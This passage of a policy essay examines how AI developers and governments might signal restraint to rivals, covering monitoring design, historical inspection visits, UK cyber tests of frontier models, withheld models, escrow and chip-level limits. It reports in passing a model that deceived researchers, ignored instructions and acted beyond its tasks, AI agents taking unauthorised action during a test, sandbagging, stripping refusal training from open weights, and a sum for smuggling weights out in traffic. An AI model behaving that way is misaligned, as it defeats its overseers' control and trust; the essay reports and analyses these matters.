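Daley has in mind an agreement in which the United States and China would both declare their large training runs. A host acting alone would face the same spiral but would get no information in return.

He proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system's technology and rules should separate the fact the rival needs from everything else, so that the host does not have to rely on inspectors to ignore the rest. The host should also be able to check what the visitors collected, kept and passed on.

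Suppose the rival wants to know whether government work took more than 3 per cent of a developer's chip-hours. The two sides could agree on a program that reads the logs inside a sealed computer and outputs only yes or no, while the host records everything that leaves the machine. This would still leak information if the visitors could rerun the program with different thresholds. Each answer can halve the range of possible figures, so ten answers would narrow the share to within a tenth of a percentage point. Daley therefore wants engineers to test such systems against repeated questions, and against visitors who combine the answers with other data.

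Daley acknowledges that filterability has limits and expects it to slow the spiral rather than stop it. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole system against a hostile state. And no safeguard in the sealed computer can control what an intelligence agency deduces from satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

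Filtering also makes it harder for a host to show benign purpose. It suits narrow facts, such as the size of a run or the share of government work, but analysts usually judge purpose from context, such as who gives the orders, which customers have to wait, and what the engineers worry about. A good filter would remove most of that context.

Daley also suggests that experts test monitoring methods together before governments settle their positions, perhaps through unofficial exercises. A developer could start by inviting foreign engineers to try to fool a monitoring device on a small cluster with no secrets in it. The test would show both sides how far they could trust the device, though it would provide no evidence of the developer's aims.

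### Three invitations

Governments have tried inviting outsiders to suspicious dual-use sites before, with very different results.

Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear facilities outside international inspection in the 1980s. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* describes how their suspicion of each other eased. In October 1985 a Brazilian air force plane flew twice over Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The next month Argentine President Raúl Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections, but Brazil agreed only to a working group. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed deep holes at Serra do Cachimbo, supposedly for a Brazilian nuclear test.

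Alfonsín then invited his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to visit Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. What he saw could easily have alarmed him. In *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*, Fleck quotes him as saying that Argentina turned out to be ten years ahead. But in September Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had mastered enrichment, before announcing it publicly, and in April 1988 he showed Alfonsín the Brazilian plant at Aramar. A joint committee began meeting every 120 days. In 1991, under new presidents, the two countries created an agency to inspect each other's nuclear material.

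In September 1987, the Soviet Union let American visitors into its radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the Reagan administration said broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), three Democratic congressmen, four aides and two scientists spent four hours there with "wide but not unlimited access". They took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They judged the building shoddy, at least two years from completion and unlikely ever to help shoot down missiles, and concluded that it did not yet violate the treaty.

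The State Department replied that tours were no substitute for effective verification. About a week later the Senate repeated its demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar, as Reagan Library (1987) records. By November 1989 the Soviet government was admitting that the radar did break the treaty, according to Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*

The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one stood deep inside the Soviet Union. Satellites had already shown its location. The visitors may have been right about the concrete, but the tour addressed only whether the station could direct a missile defence, which was one part of the dispute.

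Georgia's Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi that the United States helped build, opened in 2011. Russia accused it of hiding work on biological weapons. In July 2018 Georgia invited every member of the Biological Weapons Convention to inspect it. According to a 2018 working paper in United Nations records, nine American military personnel worked there, in a unit of a US Army research institute. Civil.ge's *Foreign Experts* reports that 22 experts and observers from 17 countries saw all areas of the site on 14 and 15 November and praised its "significant transparency".

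Russia had refused to come, and then dismissed the result as a "superficial report" by "anonymous international experts" (Agenda.ge's *Russia grills NATO, US for supporting Georgia*, 2018). In 2020 Georgia said it would admit Russian experts under the convention's procedures but not through a bilateral arrangement. Russia answered that a visit would make sense only if its experts could enter every laboratory, including those under American control, and see any document they asked for (Caucasus Watch's *Georgia to allow Russian experts access to Lugar Center, Russia protests again*).

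| | Pilcaniyeu and Aramar | Krasnoyarsk | Lugar Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 1987 and April 1988 | September 1987 | November 2018 |
| Visitors | Each country's president | Members of Congress, aides and scientists | Experts from 17 countries, but not Russia |
| Access | Tours of the enrichment plants | Several floors of one building and two of the other | All areas, over two days |
| Response of the suspicious government | Returned the invitation, later accepted inspections | Kept demanding that the Soviets dismantle the radar | Rejected the findings |

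### What made the difference

How much the observers saw does not explain the results of these visits. The experts in Tbilisi saw the most, but Russia did not change its position. Sarney could learn little from touring an enrichment plant about whether Argentina would build a bomb, and he found that Argentina was further ahead than he had thought.

Political change before the visits probably mattered more. Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both were under military rule. Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

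Political change was not enough at Krasnoyarsk, though. Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for two and a half years by the time of the visit, and the radar remained in dispute even after he and Reagan signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles three months later that allowed on-site inspections. Gorbachev's government had also invited American opposition politicians, who could embarrass the Reagan administration but had no authority to speak for it.

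Reciprocity is harder to judge. Only the South American visits were reciprocal, and Sarney may have returned the invitation because he already wanted better relations. After Krasnoyarsk, the congressmen urged the administration to let Soviet experts visit similar American sites. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested showing them Fylingdales in England, where a planned American radar had drawn Soviet complaints. Such an exchange would at least have tested whether either side wanted to settle the argument.

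Three cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that a tour is more useful for confirming a thaw than for starting one, and that it helps to invite the people who will decide what to do next. Alfonsín also gave something up by showing a rival the plant it had been spying on from the air. An aggressive Argentine government would have been less willing to do that, so Sarney may have learned more from the invitation than from the tour.

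### British tests of American models

The closest current practice in AI is in Britain, where a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests American companies' models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate voluntarily and have often given it access before release. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years of its founding in 2023.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier simulations, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports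 that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, shortly before OpenAI released it, without the safeguards that normally block hacking. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. A setup error had given the models some extra access at the start.

This is strong evidence of capability but almost no evidence of purpose. A bank looking for holes in its own network would like a model that can do this, and so would a military cyber command. AISI measured what the model did when testers told it to attack. No test of the model can show who will give it such orders after release, because that depends on contracts, customers and government plans. An American developer with strategic aims would also have little to fear from a British test, since Britain is an ally and the results would help the developer improve its product.

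For a Chinese official, the report counts against one of the four claims, because OpenAI could not say that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to harm a rival's networks. If a model failed the test, that would be only modest evidence that it couldn't do such harm. AISI has found that agents can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a model may fail because it was given too little. AISI has also studied how to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

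Results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. Seven months later GPT-6.2 Astra was successfully attacking a much harder network on every attempt, a change that a rival relying on yearly visits would have missed.

Scholars disagree about whether such news calms a rival. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states do not know what their rivals can do, and that a more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Both can be right, because openness about capability helps when the truth is less frightening than the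 rival's guess, which may not be the case after Zero Energy.

The trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe for this kind of test. If OpenAI gave Chinese experts the access that AISI had, it would be lending them a tool that breaks into well-defended networks for a few hundred dollars. Even a friendly tester adds some risk. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and it has since tightened its security (AISI). In a safer arrangement, Chinese experts would write some of the tasks, and a neutral institute would run them and send back only the scores.

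Developers already give a rival's experts one kind of access when they publish a model's weights. Anyone can then test the model for as long as they like, and the developer cannot choose the testers or edit their findings. AISI tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. American analysts can use results like these to check how far behind China's open models are, but not to find out what a Chinese developer has kept back or what the Chinese military does with its own copy.

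## Holding back at a cost

A developer that shelves a model or turns down a military contract gives up money, and a rival may take the loss as a sign of good intentions. That inference is risky because, by the earlier arithmetic, an aggressive sender will accept almost any loss to achieve domination without interference. Self-restraint is persuasive only if it means giving up something that an aggressor wants and a restrained sender can do without.

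### Nine weeks of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

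The company promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Lost sales probably cost it more. Its revenue was then running at about $30 billion a year. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. If an earlier release would have raised revenue by a tenth, which is a guess, the nine-week delay cost about half a billion dollars.

An aggressive sender would readily make the same sacrifice, because Anthropic delayed the model's sale but not its development. For nine weeks, only the company and its partners had the model. A pause in training would be a bigger sacrifice, since it would let rivals catch up. The best Chinese open models are only months behind in cyber ability, so a six-month pause might close the gap.

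### What a foreign analyst would suspect

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. An analyst in Beijing would consider other explanations too.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model | Vetted users could still get a less restricted version |
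| Liability | Only chosen organisations had access, which limited the harm that anyone could blame on Anthropic | No public sign that lawsuits were the main worry |
| Cost | After the free credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output | A company short of chips could have raised the price further and sold to anyone |
| Government use | Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials | Most of the named partners were companies with software to protect |

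Safety is the best-supported explanation for holding back, because the wider release came soon after the safeguards. But the arrangement that followed would also suit a government seeking an advantage. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the public Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. None of the named launch partners was Chinese. The press reported in April that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was starting to use Mythos. Anthropic argued in its announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

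Withholding a strong model can therefore alarm a rival. Suppose half of restrained senders and 80 per cent of aggressive ones would keep such a model from the public. Withholding it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.625, and the risk in the running example rises from 20 to 29 per cent. Anthropic was presumably thinking about hackers and customers, but Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that companies cannot choose which of their actions others treat as signals.

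Anthropic's reports to the people who maintain the software are better evidence of restraint. A secret flaw is a weapon, and reporting it gives that weapon up once the maintainers publish a fix. Chinese computers also run Linux, so the fixes protected them too. An aggressive government would have preferred to keep the flaws secret. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments that let anyone check later what it knew in April, though not whether it disclosed everything it found.

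### A model that would not obey

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives safety as the reason. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

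OpenAI probably gave up little by shelving the model. It had released GPT-6 Astra only that month and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for an improvement. OpenAI could also reverse the decision at any time, because shelving a model does not delete it. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's own staff kept using it.

The decision is very weak evidence of purpose, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an aggressive developer would have shelved this model too. A general planning a cyberattack wants a model that follows orders. OpenAI also wasn't holding back power, given how reliably the successor it did release broke into the network in the British test. But a rival that fears an accident more than conquest did learn that OpenAI will sometimes give up sales when a model fails its tests. OpenAI may not have meant to tell Beijing anything.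 CSET warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments.

### Capping the size of training runs

A developer that limited the size of its training runs would give up more, because it would fall steadily further behind. Suppose it capped them at half the size of today's largest runs. If the largest runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, and everyone's training methods kept doubling in efficiency every eight months, the developer would start about three months behind the leaders and be about ten months behind a year later.

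A cap on the size of training runs could hurt an aggressor, which would lose its chance of domination, more than a restrained sender, which would lose sales. The difference disappears if the aggressor can lift the cap when it likes. The hypothetical developer with a million chips could complete a run of 4×10^27 operations, about the size of the largest at the end of 2026 if past trends hold, in 116 days. While it kept its chips, a cap would give a rival at most four months' warning, and only if the rival noticed the run on the first day. A developer might also get round the cap by improving fine-tuning or letting finished models work longer on each problem.

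In March 2023, an open letter proposed something like a cap, asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". In November, he told the *Financial Times* that the company was working on GPT-5. Altman had not committed to waiting for any set period, and OpenAI may simply not have been ready to start in April.

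### Iran's pause, 2003–05

Iran's suspension of uranium enrichment had the same weakness as a cap, because Iran kept its equipment. In October 2003, a year after an opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment. The parties soon disagreed about what the suspension covered. Iran kept assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, until a further agreement in February 2004, and resumed making parts for them that summer. In November 2004 Iran agreed to a wider suspension, which the agreement described as voluntary and not a legal obligation. International inspectors sealed the equipment.

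In March 2005 Iran proposed a limited enrichment programme starting with about 3,000 centrifuges, but the Europeans wanted it to give up enrichment for good. Iran rejected their offer in August and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, which makes the gas that centrifuges enrich. In January 2006 it broke the seals at Natanz.

Many in the West concluded that the pause had been a trick. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, gave them some reason to when he told an Iranian council that the country had suspended work only where it had no technical problems, and had used the calm to finish the plant at Isfahan. He was defending himself against hardliners who accused him of surrender, so he had a motive to understate what he had given away. Iranian leaders concluded that restraint had won them almost nothing and had encouraged the other side to ask for more.

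Both sides missed a chance. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped a secret nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. This was a much more important concession than the one at Natanz, but Iran could not take credit for it without admitting that the programme had existed. The Europeans turned down a proposal for 3,000 centrifuges in 2005, but the 2015 agreement let Iran enrich uranium with about 5,000.

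### Refusing the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic took a large financial risk by refusing some military work. The refusal should have done very little to reassure China.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

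On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

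Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had reason to estimate high because it was suing the government, and from 26 March a preliminary injunction limited the damage. In April a federal appeals court in Washington described the financial risk as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even so, Anthropic had risked far more than its Pentagon award.

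The courts then disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the Washington court upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

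A Chinese analyst would notice that neither restriction protected China from the uses it has most reason to fear. The surveillance ban applied to surveillance of Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons reflected the technology's limits at the time, and Amodei had offered to help make such weapons more reliable. Soon afterwards, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it changed suppliers. His February statement also said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This showed that the company was willing to lose money for its principles, but those principles included keeping China behind.

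Anthropic also could not have told anyone whether the military was respecting the limits. The California court found that the limits existed only in the contract, and that the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

The government gave up nothing. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. An aggressive government can easily tolerate one reluctant company when others are willing to replace it. A rival could learn only a little more from the government's demand for unrestricted use, because a restrained government would also dislike giving a supplier a veto over its armed forces.

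The punishment may make future refusals rarer. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If other American developers now accept those demands, a foreign observer will not know whether they agree with the government or fear it.

### Giving the weights away

Publishing a model's weights is different because once thousands of people have copied the files, the developer cannot get them back, no matter who is in charge later. If the leading developer published its best model, a rival could have the same model the same day, and the developer would lose its lead.

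An aggressive leader would hate to publish its weights, and a restrained one might not like it either, since any cloud company could then sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it. For Anthropic, that would put much of a $30 billion business at risk. Suppose that 20 per cent of restrained leaders would publish and only 2 per cent of aggressive ones. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and publishing would cut the risk in the running example from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Because even restrained leaders would seldom publish, keeping the weights private would raise the risk only slightly, to 23 per cent.

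Those figures apply only to a developer that is ahead, because one that is behind has no lead to give up and can win users by giving its model away. The Trump administration said in its July 2025 AI plan that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Such releases therefore reveal little about a government's intentions, since one with strategic aims would encourage them too.

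The developer may also keep a better model private. Alibaba, a Chinese company whose open Qwen models made it popular with developers, withheld the weights of its largest one, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025. In July that year, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, which had led the American open releases, would have to be careful about what it chose to publish. Countries with equal access to a model may also differ in how much they can use it. In 2025 Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. With the same weights, the American side could run five times as many copies.

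The main argument against open weights is that they also give dangerous capabilities to everyone else. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, although its licence banned military use. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Both armed forces could then use the same model, which is roughly what someone who sees open weights as reassurance would want. But publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would also have given criminals a tool for breaking into banks and hospitals, in China as much as anywhere. Publishing the weights of models this dangerous would be the most convincing signal of restraint, but it might do the rival more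 harm than good.

Chinese developers' open releases are the nearest real test, and foreigners have mostly treated them as commerce. Some users abroad find them useful: AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, chose Qwen as the basis for a Southeast Asian language model in late 2025. American companies have been more hostile. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress about DeepSeek. Both accusers compete with the Chinese companies, so they are hardly neutral, but if they are right, some of these releases gave away abilities that had cost relatively little to develop. There is little sign that the releases have reassured the American government, which was still adding curbs on AI chips in late 2026. Since the Chinese models are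 months behind, American officials can reasonably doubt that China has given up any advantage by publishing them.

### Bush and Gorbachev, 1991

The most successful case of unilateral restraint involved tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for use on battlefields and at sea. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, about 2,150 in all. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin extended the Russian promises in January 1992. By that summer the Americans had finished their withdrawals, and the former Soviet republics had sent their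 tactical warheads back to Russia.

Bush gave up little. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, and the short-range missiles in western Germany could have hit little except the newly united Germany and its eastern neighbours. An aggressive president might have made the same offer, so giving up the weapons was, by itself, weak evidence of American intentions.

The offer worked because both governments wanted the Soviet Union's small warheads somewhere safe. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the country was breaking up, and thousands of these warheads were spread across republics that might soon be separate countries. Bush's offer let Gorbachev withdraw them without appearing to give in. Patell and Guest make a similar case for restraint in AI, which the United States would exercise for its own security rather than as a favour to a rival. The nearest equivalent in 2026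 is probably the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. It revealed almost nothing about OpenAI's purpose, but a Chinese developer has its own reasons to shelve a model that deceives its makers, and could announce that it had done so.

Washington and Moscow later disagreed about what the 1991 promises had meant. There were no inspections, and neither side had given the other a full initial count of its weapons. In October 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the promises had been gestures of goodwill and never obligations.

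## Designing the work so that its purpose shows or its misuse is blocked

Nothing physical stopped Russia from keeping weapons it had promised in 1991 to scrap. An AI developer or government could try to offer stronger reassurance by changing the work itself. It could make military AI look different from civilian AI, so that outsiders can tell them apart. It could also give up its ability to misuse a powerful model. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a harmful use impossible or very difficult, rather than merely costly.

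### Making military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone for arms control, but they think governments could partly get it out through design. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they cite missiles and space launchers as a precedent. The two diverged once armed forces put their missiles in silos and space agencies built bigger rockets to lift heavier loads. Vaynman and Volpe suggest several ways to give military AI a distinct, recognisable form.

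| Rule for military AI | How an outsider would use it | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| It runs only on special chips | Inspectors look for those chips in weapons and data centres | Run the same model on ordinary chips |
| It stays on isolated networks | Observers look for sites cut off from civilian systems | Rent ordinary computing through a front company |
| It carries a watermark, a cryptographic signature in the software | Inspectors check the signature with a public key | Leave the signature off |
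| It keeps a record of its decisions that people can read | Auditors ask for the record | Keep records for the official system and use another |

All four rules identify only the systems that a government has chosen to mark, just as uniforms identify soldiers but not spies in ordinary clothes.

Silos worked better because the armed forces wanted them anyway. A marker for AI will probably last longer if it too improves the military system. Isolated networks meet that condition, since armed forces already keep secret work off the internet. A watermark could meet it if weapons ran only software with a valid military signature, because that would also help keep out hackers. An aggressive government would then have to alter thousands of weapons before it could use an unmarked model in them. But it could still use an ordinary commercial model to plan a campaign or break into a network without altering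 anything.

A single government could impose these rules on its own armed forces by law, with auditors and protection for whistleblowers. The forces would have to stop using models that companies also sell to the public, or pay for separate versions that might miss some commercial improvements. A government that planned to exploit its companies' lead would dislike this more than one that did not, so the law would give a rival some evidence of the government's intentions if the rival could check that the forces obeyed it. However, a law that only the government itself enforces gives the rival no new way to find unmarked models.

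Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies, because AI is too widespread for one country to set the rules. Members could refuse to supply military AI to anyone who did not mark their own. Companies might join for fear of exclusion, as American chemical firms did when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the cartel could work only if secret cheating brought a small, short-lived advantage, and a rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage believes cheating would bring a large and lasting one. Markers might ease fears about drones and missiles, but they would do little to ease the fear of one dominant model.

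Designers could also separate the hardware that runs models from the hardware that trains them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that run finished models efficiently but train new ones badly. If the invented developer served its customers on 480,000 such chips, a rival could worry less that it was secretly training models on them. Engineers could probably adapt today's specialised inference chips for training, though, so manufacturers would have to design new chips that are hard to train models on.

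### Escrow

Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow, the reducible cost in which a third party holds the sender's deposit.

One question is when to return the assets. If the contract sets a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait, collect its deposit and then attack. The contract could instead delay the return until well after AI reaches an agreed level of ability, which would give the rival time to catch up. The Chinese open models that AISI tested were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, so a two-year delay would be ample if the gap stayed that small.

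The size of the deposit is a harder problem. The deposit of 50 in the running example would have to be 500 if the sender's economy grew tenfold before the moment of temptation, and no legislature is likely to approve that. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the risk of losing an artefact, even the original Declaration of Independence, probably wouldn't deter a government willing to subjugate a nuclear power.

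Finally, a state strong enough to dominate its rival may be strong enough to take its deposit back by force. If the holder can destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, the state has to strike the rival and the holder at once. The holder would also have to be willing to punish a state that had just shown its strength.

An automatic penalty would not depend on anyone having the resolve to impose it. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect a first strike by their owner. They compare it with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A power switch would work without anyone's recognition, but the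 rival could try to set it off with fake evidence of an attack.

### How many chips would have to sit abroad

Chips may be the best thing to deposit because the owner can keep using them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The chips would not need a return date, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

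By the invented developer's account, about 10 per cent of its million chips are idle or under repair, and 48 per cent serve customers. The foreign share would therefore have to exceed about 58 per cent to constrain the developer's other work. If the host seized only that much, the developer could abandon its customers and continue its experiments, training and government work on the remaining chips. It would lose a great deal of money, but an aggressive government might accept that.

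The effect of a larger seizure depends on where the weights are. If the only copy of the best model is abroad, the developer loses the model too and has to train another. A run of 4×10^27 operations would take 116 days on all million chips, and proportionately longer on just the share at home. If the developer has copied the weights home, it can use the model immediately. In AISI's tests, which give a rough idea of what the model could do, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on a well-defended network cost $168, which would pay for 56 chip-hours at $3 an hour.

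| Share of chips abroad | Time to train a replacement at home | Attacks a day that the home chips could run with copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 230 days | 214,000 |
| 70% | Just over a year | 129,000 |
| 90% | About 3 years | 43,000 |
| 99% | About 32 years | 4,300 |

The training times assume that the developer gets no new chips or better methods, so the real delays would be shorter. Still, if the weights were locked abroad, a foreign share of about 70 per cent could make the developer lose its lead over a rival only months behind. The developer could still attack thousands of networks a day if it had a copy at home, even with a foreign share of 99 per cent. The seizure would also come too late if the developer's government needed only a few hours to win.

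Keeping the weights abroad would be difficult. Suppose they take up two terabytes, and each of the 480,000 chips serving customers sends out 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes a token. An owner who hid the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic could bring them home in about 29 hours. The developer would also have to add chips abroad regularly to maintain the foreign share. If it doubled its chips in a year and kept all the new ones at home, a foreign share of 70 per cent would fall to 35 per cent.

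The choice of host country matters as much as the number of chips. A close ally might never dare to seize them, while a friend of the rival might seize them on a pretext. Companies also have ordinary reasons to put chips abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes Silicon Valley companies exploring moving some of their computing overseas, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hoping to attract it. Hosting chips in those countries is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the host has the right and the means to seize them.

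### Limits built into the chips

Hardware-enabled guarantees could keep weights in one place or block some kinds of training altogether. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure to each AI chip, together with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The system could work like this:

1. The keyholders agree on a rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs.
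2. The second processor checks each job and blocks any that would break the rule.
3. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device disables itself.
4. Anyone who wants to change the rule needs digital signatures from the keyholders.

A government that gave one of the keys to a neutral body could not loosen the rule alone, even after an election. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which chips start a training run only after every party has cryptographically approved it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider licences that would let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing.

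A rival would first suspect a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. That would require the rival's help, so it would not be unilateral. A government acting alone could publish its design and let foreign engineers attack sample chips.

The factory could also secretly produce rigged devices. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were rigged, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them, but only a 10 per cent chance if 100 were. A secret training programme would need many rigged devices, but a thief might need only one to extract a finished model. The developer would also have to account for all its older chips, which have no such limits.

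Military purpose would be hard to detect even with a perfect device. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip could hardly detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A practical rule would have to use something easier to measure, such as the size of a run or the location of the chip. But a cap on run size would restrict commercial work just as much as military work.

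Governments may also want different rules. A state that is ahead would prefer to promise only that it will not threaten other countries' survival, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. It could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. A state that is behind has reason to demand a limit on the lead itself, because it will have less bargaining power by the time some unforeseen weapon appears. Neither promise is available yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology for them could take several years to develop.

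### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1986, Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack. In the version that Patell and Guest consider, a lock keeps the weapon from firing until a program determines from sensor data that an enemy attack has begun.

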